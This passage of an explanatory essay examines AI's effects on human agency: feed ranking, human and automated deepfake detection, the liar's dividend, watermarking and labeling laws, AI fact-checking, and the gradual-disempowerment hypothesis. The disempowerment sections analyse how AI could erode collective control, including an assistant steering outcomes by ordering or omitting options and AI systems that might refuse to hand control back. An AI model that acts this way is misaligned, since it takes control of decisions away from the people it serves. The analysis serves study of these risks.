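The argument is conceptual, and Ji offers no evidence on how often this happens. It is also hard to tell an illusory choice from a real one, since people drifted into careers long before AI. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets have always influenced what people want, but argues that AI compresses many slow, open-ended influences into one quick path. This seems most plausible for people who have nobody else to ask, since someone with a career adviser and a relative in the field can treat a ranking as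 one opinion among several.

Ji wants AI systems to disclose the limits of their predictions and to keep alternatives visible before people commit to a choice. Ji also wants institutions to help people return to options that a bad recommendation led them to abandon. These proposals are sensible even if the illusion turns out to be rare.

### Who controls the filter

One reply to worries about ranking is that people always choose from options that have been filtered in some way. Newspaper editors decide what goes on the front page, and alphabetical lists favor names near the start of the alphabet. Chronological order isn't neutral either. An expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that it puts no limit on people who post constantly to get attention. In the 2020 experiment, it also exposed people to more untrustworthy content. On this view,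 the important questions are who controls the filter and whether users can change it.

People may not change how a feed is ranked even when they can. In 2023, when X offered both an algorithmic and a chronological feed, 76% of participants in a study by Gauthier and colleagues used the algorithmic one, which was the default. The 24% who used the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college education and more likely to use X for news. Many of the others may have preferred the algorithmic feed, but the figures don't distinguish preference from habit.

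Controls also don't always work well. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) analyzed recommendations to 22,722 YouTube users. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, but clicking "Not interested" prevented only 11%. YouTube may have improved these buttons since. Companies can also make controls hard to use. EPIC's *Good Luck Opting Out* examined how 38 companies let people refuse the sale or sharing of their data, and found that some required people to fill in several forms or log in first.

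Platforms can ask people what they want to see instead of inferring it from clicks. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have contained more posts from users' own political side. People who control their own filter may therefore choose a narrower view than a platform would give them. Respecting their agency means accepting some of this narrowing, although a platform can still show them what they are leaving out.

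Control over a feed is also less useful if it comes after an algorithm has changed which accounts people follow. People who tried X's algorithm and then went back to chronological order would have found about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left chronological order, because of the accounts they now followed. To get their old feed back, they would have to remember which accounts they had added and unfollow them.

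The recruiter needs a different kind of control, because she is choosing for an employer and can't know what the system left out. She could have it drop one criterion at a time and show her how the shortlist changes. If six of the ten names change when the system ignores gaps in employment, she knows it was rejecting people largely for those gaps, and she can decide whether they matter for the job.

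## Telling real from synthetic media

People still have to decide whether to believe the videos that a ranking system puts in their feeds. Suppose a video shows a mayor taking an envelope of cash. A viewer could wrong an honest mayor by believing an AI fake, or excuse a corrupt one by dismissing a genuine video as AI. Reducing one of these errors can increase the other, since a person who believes no videos will never fall for a fake but will also reject every genuine one.

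A judge may admit a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered media that people could mistake for a real recording, or may doubt a recording that is real. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which deals with the International Criminal Court, treats the second danger as the greater concern. If a video shows a commander giving an unlawful order, he can claim that someone cloned his voice, and the claim may help him even if the judges eventually reject it.

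### How well people spot fakes

*As good as chance* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy at telling real from synthetic media was 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9 to 62.1), where guessing would give 50%. People did best with audio (62%), followed by video (57%), images (53%) and text (52%), but none of these results was clearly better than chance.

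Suppose a viewer is right 55% of the time on both real and fake videos, and half of the videos she sees are fake. Out of 200 videos, she will call 55 of the 100 fakes "fake", but also 45 of the 100 real ones. When she calls a video fake, the probability that it is fake therefore rises only from 50% to 55%. If one video in 20 were fake, it would rise from 5% to about 6%.

Most of the papers in that analysis tested older fakes. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. About 118 volunteers, mostly students, watched silent five-second clips of people speaking in public. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the AI clips. If half the clips were AI-generated, about 69% of their "fake" verdicts would be right. That is better than in the example, but still a poor basis for accusing anyone.

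Detection rates varied widely between generators. Participants caught 76.5% of the clips from one commercial generator, Grok Imagine, but only 25.2% of those that the LTX 2.3 model produced from the first frame of a real video. Since they also called 24.0% of real clips fake, they apparently couldn't tell the LTX clips from real ones. The same people caught 70% to 75% of the fakes in two other collections, which contain mostly swapped or animated faces, so their low score on the new clips wasn't due to carelessness.

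Results for still images are less consistent. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people classified 85.2% of portraits correctly, although the fakes came from leading generators of July 2025. Two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were fakes, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people classified 54% of images correctly. Pavão deliberately picked difficult images, which probably explains much of the gap, but someone who wants to deceive people will also pick the most convincing image.

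In Kim and Kim's experiment, accuracy among people using phones fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or roughly 24 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

AI-generated voices and text also often fool people. In studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases, and after a five-minute conversation they mistook text from GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time. These figures cover only the fakes, so they don't measure how well people tell fake from real. Someone who trusts every voice, for example, will also be right about all the real ones.

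People detect fakes somewhat better with help. In the 2024 meta-analysis, accuracy reached 65% in experiments that gave people feedback, AI support or videos with exaggerated flaws. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, a meta-analysis by Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), reports accuracy of 56.1% overall and 62.2% in experiments that tried to raise it. But *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, reports mixed results from such attempts. A flaw that people learn to look for may also be missing from the next generator's output.

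### When people call real evidence fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fabricated. Public education about deepfakes could help liars. As the Brennan Center explains the professors' theory, people who learn how realistic deepfakes have become will more readily believe a false claim that a real video is fake.

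Schiff and colleagues (2025) tested whether politicians can reduce opposition by calling a real scandal misinformation, in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants saw a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. Some also saw an invented reply in which he called the story misinformation. When people read about the scandal as text, the reply worked. In the first experiment, 44% opposed the politician if he kept silent, and 32% to 34% if he claimed misinformation. When people watched the scandal on video, the claim failed in three of four comparisons. The exception was a November 2022 comparison in which the politician also blamed his opponents.

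Calling a story misinformation was not significantly more effective than simply denying it, though it was more effective than apologizing. Much of the benefit may therefore come from denying the story in any form, which politicians did long before deepfakes.

Genuine video may also be less convincing evidence than it used to be. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an early 2024 experiment in which 182 people in Germany watched real footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech and were told of an allegation that the politician was drunk. Some participants then read an apology, and others read a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. They were also more inclined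 to think that someone had manipulated the video.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments used different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared claims about video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk. Some of the 1.2-point gap may therefore come from the apology hurting the politician. Grohmann and colleagues also point out that half of the videos in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to doubt. Their own sample was small and consisted mostly of students. Together, the experiments suggest that falsely calling a video a deepfake can work, but they don't show how often it works better than saying nothing.

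People can also doubt real footage when nobody in it is lying. *Liar's dividend*, an online encyclopedia entry, cites a New York Times report from March 2026, during the war in Iran. The report said that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had posted a "proof of life" video while AI was making people doubt what was real. People who already suspected that his videos were fake had little reason to believe another one.

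### Whether warnings help

A good warning should make people doubt fakes more than it makes them doubt real recordings. Warnings about a particular video partly achieve this. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone apparently admitting guilt. A warning that the video was a deepfake made people more likely to recognize it as one. But the false confession still influenced their view of the person's guilt, even among those who said they believed the warning.

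Some participants got only a general warning that deepfakes exist. The warning made them no more likely to think the confession video was fake, but it lowered their belief that the person was guilty. Since the confession was false, the added doubt happened to be justified. If a general warning has the same effect on people who watch a real confession, it will make their judgments less accurate.

A deepfake can damage the reputation of the person it depicts even when viewers doubt it. *Beyond Credibility* reports an experiment with 802 people. Participants found a deepfake of a politician hardly credible, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of him. PsyPost reports a similar result from the United States and another country, though most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

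Platforms may also label content as AI-made, whether or not it is misleading. According to *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), such labels make people think the content is less accurate, which is a disadvantage when the content is true. The labels did not increase participants' general concern about misinformation, so the experiment provides no evidence that labeling makes people distrust everything.

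A label can also affect the posts around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after someone has explained the labeling policy to them. A platform that labels only half its fakes could therefore make the other half more convincing. Creators may also have a reason to avoid labels, since *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) mentions studies in which labeled posts got less engagement.

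### Signed records, watermarks and detectors

Accurate labels require some way of knowing where an item came from. A provenance record is a verifiable account of that origin and of any later changes. When a photographer takes a picture, her camera can calculate a short code from the file's contents and sign it with a secret key. If she crops the picture, her editing software adds the change to the record and signs the new version. A viewer's software recalculates the code and checks the signatures. If someone has altered the picture without signing the change, the recalculated code won't match the signed one.

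A valid record proves which key signed the file and that nobody has changed the file since, but the photographer could still have staged the scene or photographed a screen.

A watermark is a pattern that an AI generator hides in its output to mark it as artificial. The generator makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound, or slightly favors certain words in a text. Software designed to detect the pattern can then check for it. Finding it is good evidence that the item came from that generator, unless someone has copied the pattern onto a real photo to discredit it. A watermark doesn't show that the content is false, since people also use AI to illustrate true stories.

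Automated detectors look for traces that AI tends to leave and estimate how likely an item is to be fake. They don't need cooperation from the photographer or the generator's developer.

| | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows | What happens on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Who signed the file, and that it hasn't changed since | Almost nothing, because most genuine files have no record | A platform can lose the record when it compresses the file, and a screenshot doesn't copy it |
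| Watermark | The item probably came from a generator that uses this mark | Little, because some generators add no mark and people can remove others | The mark can survive compression and screenshots, but the platform has to look for it and tell users |
| Detector | The item resembles fakes the detector has learned from | Little, especially if the generator is new | Compression can remove the traces, and the platform has to run the detector and show the result |

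Detectors do badly when generators change. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on new videos. The detectors' developers had trained them on an older collection of manipulated faces. Each detector's score was how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector scored 69.7% on the new videos, and several were close to 50%. One scored 94.3% on a collection of face swaps and animated faces but 49.8% on the new videos.

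Training on newer fakes sometimes helped, but unpredictably. After the researchers retrained the best detector on videos from one new generator, it scored at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators but did not improve on the fourth. Retraining it on videos from a second generator barely changed its average score, and using a third lowered it. A company buying a detector therefore can't use its past accuracy to predict how well it will detect next year's fakes.

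Detectors and people make different mistakes. Several detectors scored around 80% or higher on the LTX clips that people couldn't distinguish from real ones. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends detectors as a last resort when a file has no usable record or watermark. It also describes them as the main defense against people who use open-source or custom-built generators, since those users can leave out the watermark.

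### What the labeling rules require

The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but left most of its labeling duties in place. Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial, as far as technically feasible. Generators already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

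Article 50 also requires organizations and professionals who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. For obvious satire or fiction, they can do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work. They must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest too, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A publisher can therefore avoid the label by adding a human reviewer, and readers can't tell how carefully that person checked the text.

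California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day in August, covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for checking whether the provider's system made an item. From January 2027, large platforms will also have to show users the provenance data that files contain, and may not knowingly remove it. This could help viewers more than the duty to add the data, because they can't use data that a platform has deleted.

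The rules will mostly identify content from companies and people who obey them. A fraudster won't disclose his deepfake, and he can use a generator that adds no mark. As compliance improves, people may also come to treat an unmarked video as real, which would make his fake more effective.

### Whether AI fact-checking teaches people to check

Readers can also ask an AI system whether a claim is true, instead of inspecting the video or image that comes with it. Churina and colleagues tested whether this makes people better at checking claims on their own. They recruited 961 Americans and split them into four groups. One group got a verdict and its sources from Althea, a fact-checking system that searches for evidence. Another used Althea to explore the evidence step by step, for example by examining a source's record or the arguments on each side. A third searched for evidence without Althea,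 and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, those who returned judged claims they had not seen before, without help.

| How people checked | Correct right after the first session | Correct ten days later, on new claims |
|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict with sources | 84% | 61% |
| Guided exploration with Althea | 84% | 59% |
| Their own search | 73% | 77% |
| No checking, unrelated news | 59% | 61% |

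Althea helped people a lot in judging claims while they had it, but ten days later they were no better or worse at judging new claims than people who had only read the news. Even on the claims they had checked with Althea, their accuracy fell from about 85% to 58%. Guided exploration, which should have taught people more than being given a verdict, had no lasting advantage in accuracy.

The finding that Althea's users learned nothing lasting about new claims is fairly solid, because Churina and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two Althea groups and the news group. The success of people who searched for themselves is less certain, because the researchers recruited that group later and only 46% of it came back, compared with 67% to 75% of the others. Perhaps the better fact-checkers were more likely to return, but those who dropped out would have had to average about 47% for the whole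 group to be no better than the others.

Searching alone does not always help. Churina and colleagues cite earlier research in which looking up a false claim online could increase people's belief in it. People who had searched for themselves also rated the follow-up session 3.5 out of 5, while every other session got at least 4.4. A school could accept the lower rating because it wants students to learn, but someone who only wants to know whether one rumor is true is probably better off with Althea.

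### Judging the source instead

Since inspection works so poorly, it may be more sensible to ask who published a video and whether anyone independent confirms it. People already have to judge text this way, because anyone can type a false sentence that looks just like a true one. On this view, AI makes video more like text, which is a loss that societies know how to live with.

People consider the source when they judge a video. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment in which participants thought a deepfake of a witness contained more reliable information when the researchers had presented the witness as highly credible. They were no less likely to think the video was fake. A person's good reputation can therefore make a fabricated statement seem more reliable. Viewers need to know whether a reputable source published the recording, because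 a reputable person can appear in a fake.

People may also choose their sources for political reasons. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on an AI-made recording that supposedly showed Sudan's army chief ordering an attack on civilians. Most commenters distrusted the recording, but mainly because it conflicted with their political views, and only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. They were right that it was fake, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a real recording.

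A cloned voice on the phone is harder to handle because the caller is faking the source itself. If a credit officer gets a call from someone who sounds like an applicant's employer, she won't learn much by listening closely, but she can hang up and call the company on a number she has found herself.

Fears that people will soon stop believing anything go beyond the evidence. Grohmann and colleagues did not find that false claims lowered trust in the media, and neither did Schiff and colleagues when they compared such claims with silence. In the study by Grohmann and colleagues, people who mistook the real video for a deepfake did tend to trust the media less, but the link was weak, and their distrust may have come first. These experiments exposed people to only one or two claims, so they can't rule out a gradual decline over years of exposure. Trust also had little room to fall in the experiments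 by Schiff and colleagues, where only 23% to 33% of the people who had seen no false claim said they trusted the media.

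## Whether many delegated decisions add up to a loss of collective control

A bank that lets AI settle routine loans, a council that lets it rank housing applications and a ministry that lets it draft rules may each have good reasons. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that many such decisions could together leave people unable to steer their economies and governments, without any AI system seizing power. This loss would be collective, and it could happen even if each person were happy with the AI they used. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in single conversations with Claude, but a gradual decline over years in people's trust, or in their control over the institutions that govern them, is hard to measure.

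### The argument and its premises

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) introduced the term. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Companies, governments and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. AI reduces that need by doing the work, including the work of making decisions.
3. Competition rewards organizations that delegate to AI and punishes those that hold back.
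4. The changes reinforce one another, so people who lose influence in one area find it harder to defend their influence in others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that institutions would slowly stop serving human interests and that people could not reverse this. According to Jedlička (2026), who critiques their argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, they expect people to lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions, AI-made content to transform culture, and an effective AI-run bureaucracy to leave no room for democratic participation.

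A conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise behind it seems plausible. Someone who gives each of four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8⁴).

Institutions depend on people to some degree. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep people healthy and employed, and a company whose workers can strike has a reason to listen to them. But institutions also serve many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, though pensioners may be protected because they vote. The argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that elections, laws and habits would not keep institutions serving people once the economic need had gone. The nearest comparison is oil states, whose governments need less from their taxpayers, and the evidence from them is mixed. Several are autocracies,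 but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

Among US companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to census figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). But a company that uses AI may need just as many people as before. The software company that He and colleagues studied let automated reviewers take over much of the checking and still employed programmers. The most important workers for this premise may be soldiers, police officers and officials, because a government can't enforce an order that nobody will carry out. The public would lose much less leverage if the government replaced its accountants.

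The premise about competition has better support. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding people to an AI that already outperforms them tends to make the results worse. If a bank with such an AI gets 200,000 applications a year and each human review costs €10, a rival without reviewers saves €2 million and also makes better decisions, so delegation can spread without anyone being careless. However, a law that makes every bank review its decisions removes that advantage, at least among the banks it covers. Courts and insurers can also make careless delegation expensive.

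Jedlička mainly objects to the claim that the changes reinforce one another. In the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues, and in a similar one by Kasirzadeh (2025), each change makes the next one worse, and society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička finds this implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. People act on what they believe is happening, so customers who think a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their influence might organize against it, or fight over it, long before it could do so. Jedlička calls social upheaval set off by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity".

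This is a good objection to the claim that the decline will be smooth and inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would work. A strike by people whose jobs AI can do costs their employer little, so resistance probably has its best chance early, while institutions still need the people who are resisting. Jedlička also expects futures that branch, reverse or change abruptly, and some of those futures could be worse than a slow decline.

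### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of the research organization RAND, proposes a way to measure loss of collective control. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members.

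Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for decisive coalitions, the groups that decide: how these coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also distinguish three ways AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and join decisive coalitions. In agenda control, AI systems affect which options reach the people who choose.

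A company board with five seats shows how the counting works. If the board decides by majority, any three members are a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three members out of five. Suppose AI systems take over the seats one at a time:

| AI seats | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
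| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the third AI seat, the humans lose the ability to pass anything alone and the AI systems gain it, but much of the change comes earlier. The first AI seat cuts the number of all-human coalitions from ten to four. With two AI seats, the humans still have a majority, but all three must agree to pass anything without AI support.

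The count treats each seat as independent, but AI seats may not be. If the same model fills two seats, it will probably vote the same way in both. Only one of the three humans then has to agree for that vote to win, which would happen seven times out of eight if the humans voted at random. This fits a warning in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) that a few models and companies could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately.

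No single metric is enough. The minimal coalitions have three members in every row of the table, so their size wouldn't reveal that AI had taken over the board. But it would change if the company shrank the board from five humans to three, because two members could then settle everything, even though no AI system had a vote.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. On the board, this would happen if every decision required the agreement of the same three AI seats and nobody else's. Having a single minimal coalition isn't always alarming, since a jury that must be unanimous also has only one, made up of all the jurors. A human dictator is a minimal coalition of one. The danger depends on who is in the coalition and whether anyone outside it can change the rules.

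For elections, the military and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. Such a rule would need careful wording. Three human seats out of five would prevent an AI-only majority, but if one human disagreed, the other two would need an AI vote to win. With four human seats, the remaining three would still have a majority.

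Counting seats is also a poor measure of what people do with them. The credit officer has the formal power to block any refusal, even if she confirms every one. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux names some warning signs that depend more on practice, including how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decisions an AI system handles. The time people have and the range of the system's tasks are probably easier to interpret than override rates, which are ambiguous.

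### How the order of votes can decide the result

An AI system can influence a decision without having a vote. Suppose three councillors have money for one project, which could be a library, a park or a road. The first councillor ranks them library, park, road. The second ranks them park, road, library, and the third ranks them road, library, park. They vote on two options at a time, and an AI assistant suggests the order of the votes.

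| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B, with the first and second councillors | B against A | A, with the first and third |
| A against B | A, with the first and third | A against C | C, with the second and third |
| A against C | C, with the second and third | C against B | B, with the first and second |

The winner is whichever option the assistant holds back until the second vote. The order of the options therefore decides the outcome, even though all the voters are human and vote freely and honestly.

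This works only because the preferences form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the third councillor preferred C to B and B to A, the park would beat both other options in any order. The assistant could still defeat it by leaving it off the list, since the road would then beat the library. Leaving an option out is therefore more powerful than changing the order, and the recruiter with a shortlist of ten has the same problem.

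Councillors who understand the voting order can also defend themselves by voting tactically. If the first vote is B against C, the second councillor can see that her favorite, B, would go on to lose to A, her last choice, so she can vote for C and get her second choice. But she has to know the order and the others' preferences in advance, and tactical voting can't help her choose a park that isn't on the list. Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways because people don't miss options they never knew about.

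The experiments with reordered feeds suggest that ranking usually changes political attitudes only slightly. But in a council vote, a small change in the list can reverse the result. To detect this, an auditor would have to look at the options the assistant rejected, because the voting record would look normal.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

People could also lose collective control if they know less as a group, even if they keep their votes. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses an economic model to show how individually sensible uses of AI could reduce this shared knowledge.

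In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge, and each makes the other more useful. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from bonds, and knowledge of her own situation, such as when she will need the money. When a person makes an effort to learn, she finds out about her own situation and also adds a little to what the community knows. Most of the benefit of that addition goes to other people, so nobody has much reason to make it for its own sake. AI gives people advice about their own situation, so they learn less themselves and contribute less.

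Suppose, for example, that 1,000 programmers each solve ten unusual bugs a year and write up one in ten on a shared forum, adding 1,000 entries a year. If a fifth of all entries go out of date each year, the forum settles at 5,000 useful ones. If AI then solves 60% of the bugs and nobody writes those up, programmers add only 400 entries a year, and the forum shrinks to 2,000 useful ones.

This erosion becomes collapse only if the poorer forum also makes learning less worthwhile, so that programmers put in less effort, write up even fewer bugs and make the forum poorer still. Once general knowledge falls below a critical level, this cycle can continue until almost none is left. In the model, collapse can happen when AI is accurate enough and people cut their own learning sharply in response. The AI's personal advice then loses its value, because people no longer have the general knowledge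 to use it.

In the model, more accurate AI can therefore leave everyone worse off. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, the analysis points to a temporary moratorium on AI agents while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. A cap would mean deliberately giving people worse advice, which would be hard to defend to someone with an urgent medical question. In the model, better sharing of what people know, for example through public forums and open repositories, helps without making the advice worse.

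The evidence so far is thin. The Stone Center describes falling activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow and on Wikipedia as suggestive. People may also post less because a forum already contains answers to most of their questions. The working paper had not been peer reviewed when the center released it in February 2026.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured the model's key quantity, how much people reduce their effort in response to AI. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That objection is only partly convincing because, according to the Stone Center, knowledge in the model would still erode unless AI added a great deal to it. The critique also questions the fixed division between two kinds of knowledge and the political prospects of the proposed remedy, and it cites the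 long history of similar alarms about earlier technologies.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical groups of people who each make one choice, with no overlap between generations. In real communities, older people who learned without AI can teach younger ones. Robbins argues that including them would change the model's results about stability. Their teaching should at least slow a collapse, but each generation can pass on only what it has learned. Bainbridge reported the same concern about plant operators.

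A second model suggests that the design of AI systems matters as well as how much people use them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI that pools people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Local systems, trained on data about one topic or community, do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. Both models derive their results from assumptions and don't estimate how well those assumptions describe today's chatbots.

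### What 272 experts thought in late 2025

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI over the years 2025 to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated severity from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance of a catastrophe, both if organizations and governments carried on as usual and if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. These five risks had the highest severity:

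| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Loss of human agency was not among these five or the five risks that experts most often chose as a top concern. But concentration of power and competition are both part of the argument for gradual disempowerment. About 24% of the experts named concentration of power among their three greatest concerns, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 27%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th in severity. This may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but could all name any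 risk as a concern.

These ratings are a poor test of gradual disempowerment. They cover only five years, and a slow loss of control could take decades. A "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, the collapse of democracy around the world or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and people could lose that much money while staying in control. Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarize what experts believe and are not measured frequencies.

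The experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and held AI developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. The risks closest to this argument are concentration of power and competition. *Unmitigated?* examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that almost none acknowledged either as a risk of AI. A company may be managing a risk without publishing anything about it, but then outsiders can't tell whether it is.

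### Objections to the argument

The simplest objection is that people can take back what they have delegated. A bank can cancel its contract with an AI supplier, and a parliament can repeal a law. Australia gave up Robodebt's income averaging, which involved no AI, after more than four years.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why AI-driven losses might be different. AI systems in control would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated. The first reason applies only after people have lost control, so it isn't evidence that they will lose it. The other two problems could arise much earlier, and an organization can test for them.

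Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess 400 loan applications a day, and an officer can assess 20 a day without it. The bank would need 20 officers to do without the system. If it has kept only five, 300 applications a day would go unassessed. The bank would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would mean closing most of its lending business. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A bank could do this by running one branch without AI for a week each year.

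Another objection is that AI gives ordinary people abilities that used to belong to experts and large organizations. Boudreaux says his agency has grown in many ways because he can now write apps and build simulations. Beacock and colleagues interviewed daily chatbot users who felt similar gains. A tenants' group that cannot afford an accountant can now ask AI to look for errors in its landlord's charges.

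These gains are compatible with a collective loss. If AI helps all 500 applicants for a job write better letters, each can do more, but none has gained any influence over who gets hired. The tenants are in a better position, because they may be able to challenge a decision they previously had to accept. So the objection has force where AI helps people influence shared decisions, and much less where it only helps them do their own tasks. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory to giving groups of people a say in how developers build and run AI systems, and presents this as a first step.

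Human institutions already exclude most people. A cleaner has no seat on her company's board, so she loses no vote if AI systems replace three of its directors. On this view, the RAND model risks treating a small elite's power as everyone's. An AI system could even be fairer to the cleaner than the directors were.

This is a strong objection to measuring everyone's agency by the number of human seats, but a weaker one to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. The cleaner had some influence without a seat because the directors needed someone to clean the building and knew that she could leave. She loses that influence if a machine does her job, whoever sits on the board. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* adds that voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but may have no comparable control over AI systems and may not find out why a system acted as it did. Many private companies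 are also opaque and unelected, so this difference is clearest when AI takes over decisions from public officials.

Finally, a model can show that something is possible without showing that it is likely. The RAND model describes what a loss of control would look like and offers ways to track it, but it doesn't predict how many seats people will give up. The first model by Acemoglu and colleagues predicts collapse only if people reduce their learning enough, and nobody knows whether they do. Neither model is a forecast, but the lack of one isn't reassuring, because nobody has estimated that the probability is low.

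### What evidence could settle the dispute

People who expect gradual disempowerment need evidence from real institutions more than further theoretical models. Researchers could follow a few dozen banks, welfare offices and ministries for ten years and record who can make the final decision, what share of planted errors reviewers catch and how many people could still do the work without AI. Declines on these measures would show that people were losing control. To show that people were also worse off, researchers would also have to show that decisions were moving away from what the affected people wanted and that attempts to correct this were failing.

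The economists' claim is easier to test. Researchers could give a random half of a large group of programmers access to AI agents and count how many solutions each half contributes to public forums over a year. They would also have to check whether the AI developers published anything that made up for any missing contributions.

Skeptics could make their case without proving that disempowerment is impossible. They could point to organizations that relied on AI for years and then took decisions back with reasonable effort, and such examples would be especially strong if the experienced staff had already left. They would also need examples of people who kept their political influence after employers stopped needing their work. To support Jedlička's view that society will push back, protests would have to change what companies and governments delegate, and the change would have to last after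 competitors elsewhere had gone ahead with delegation.
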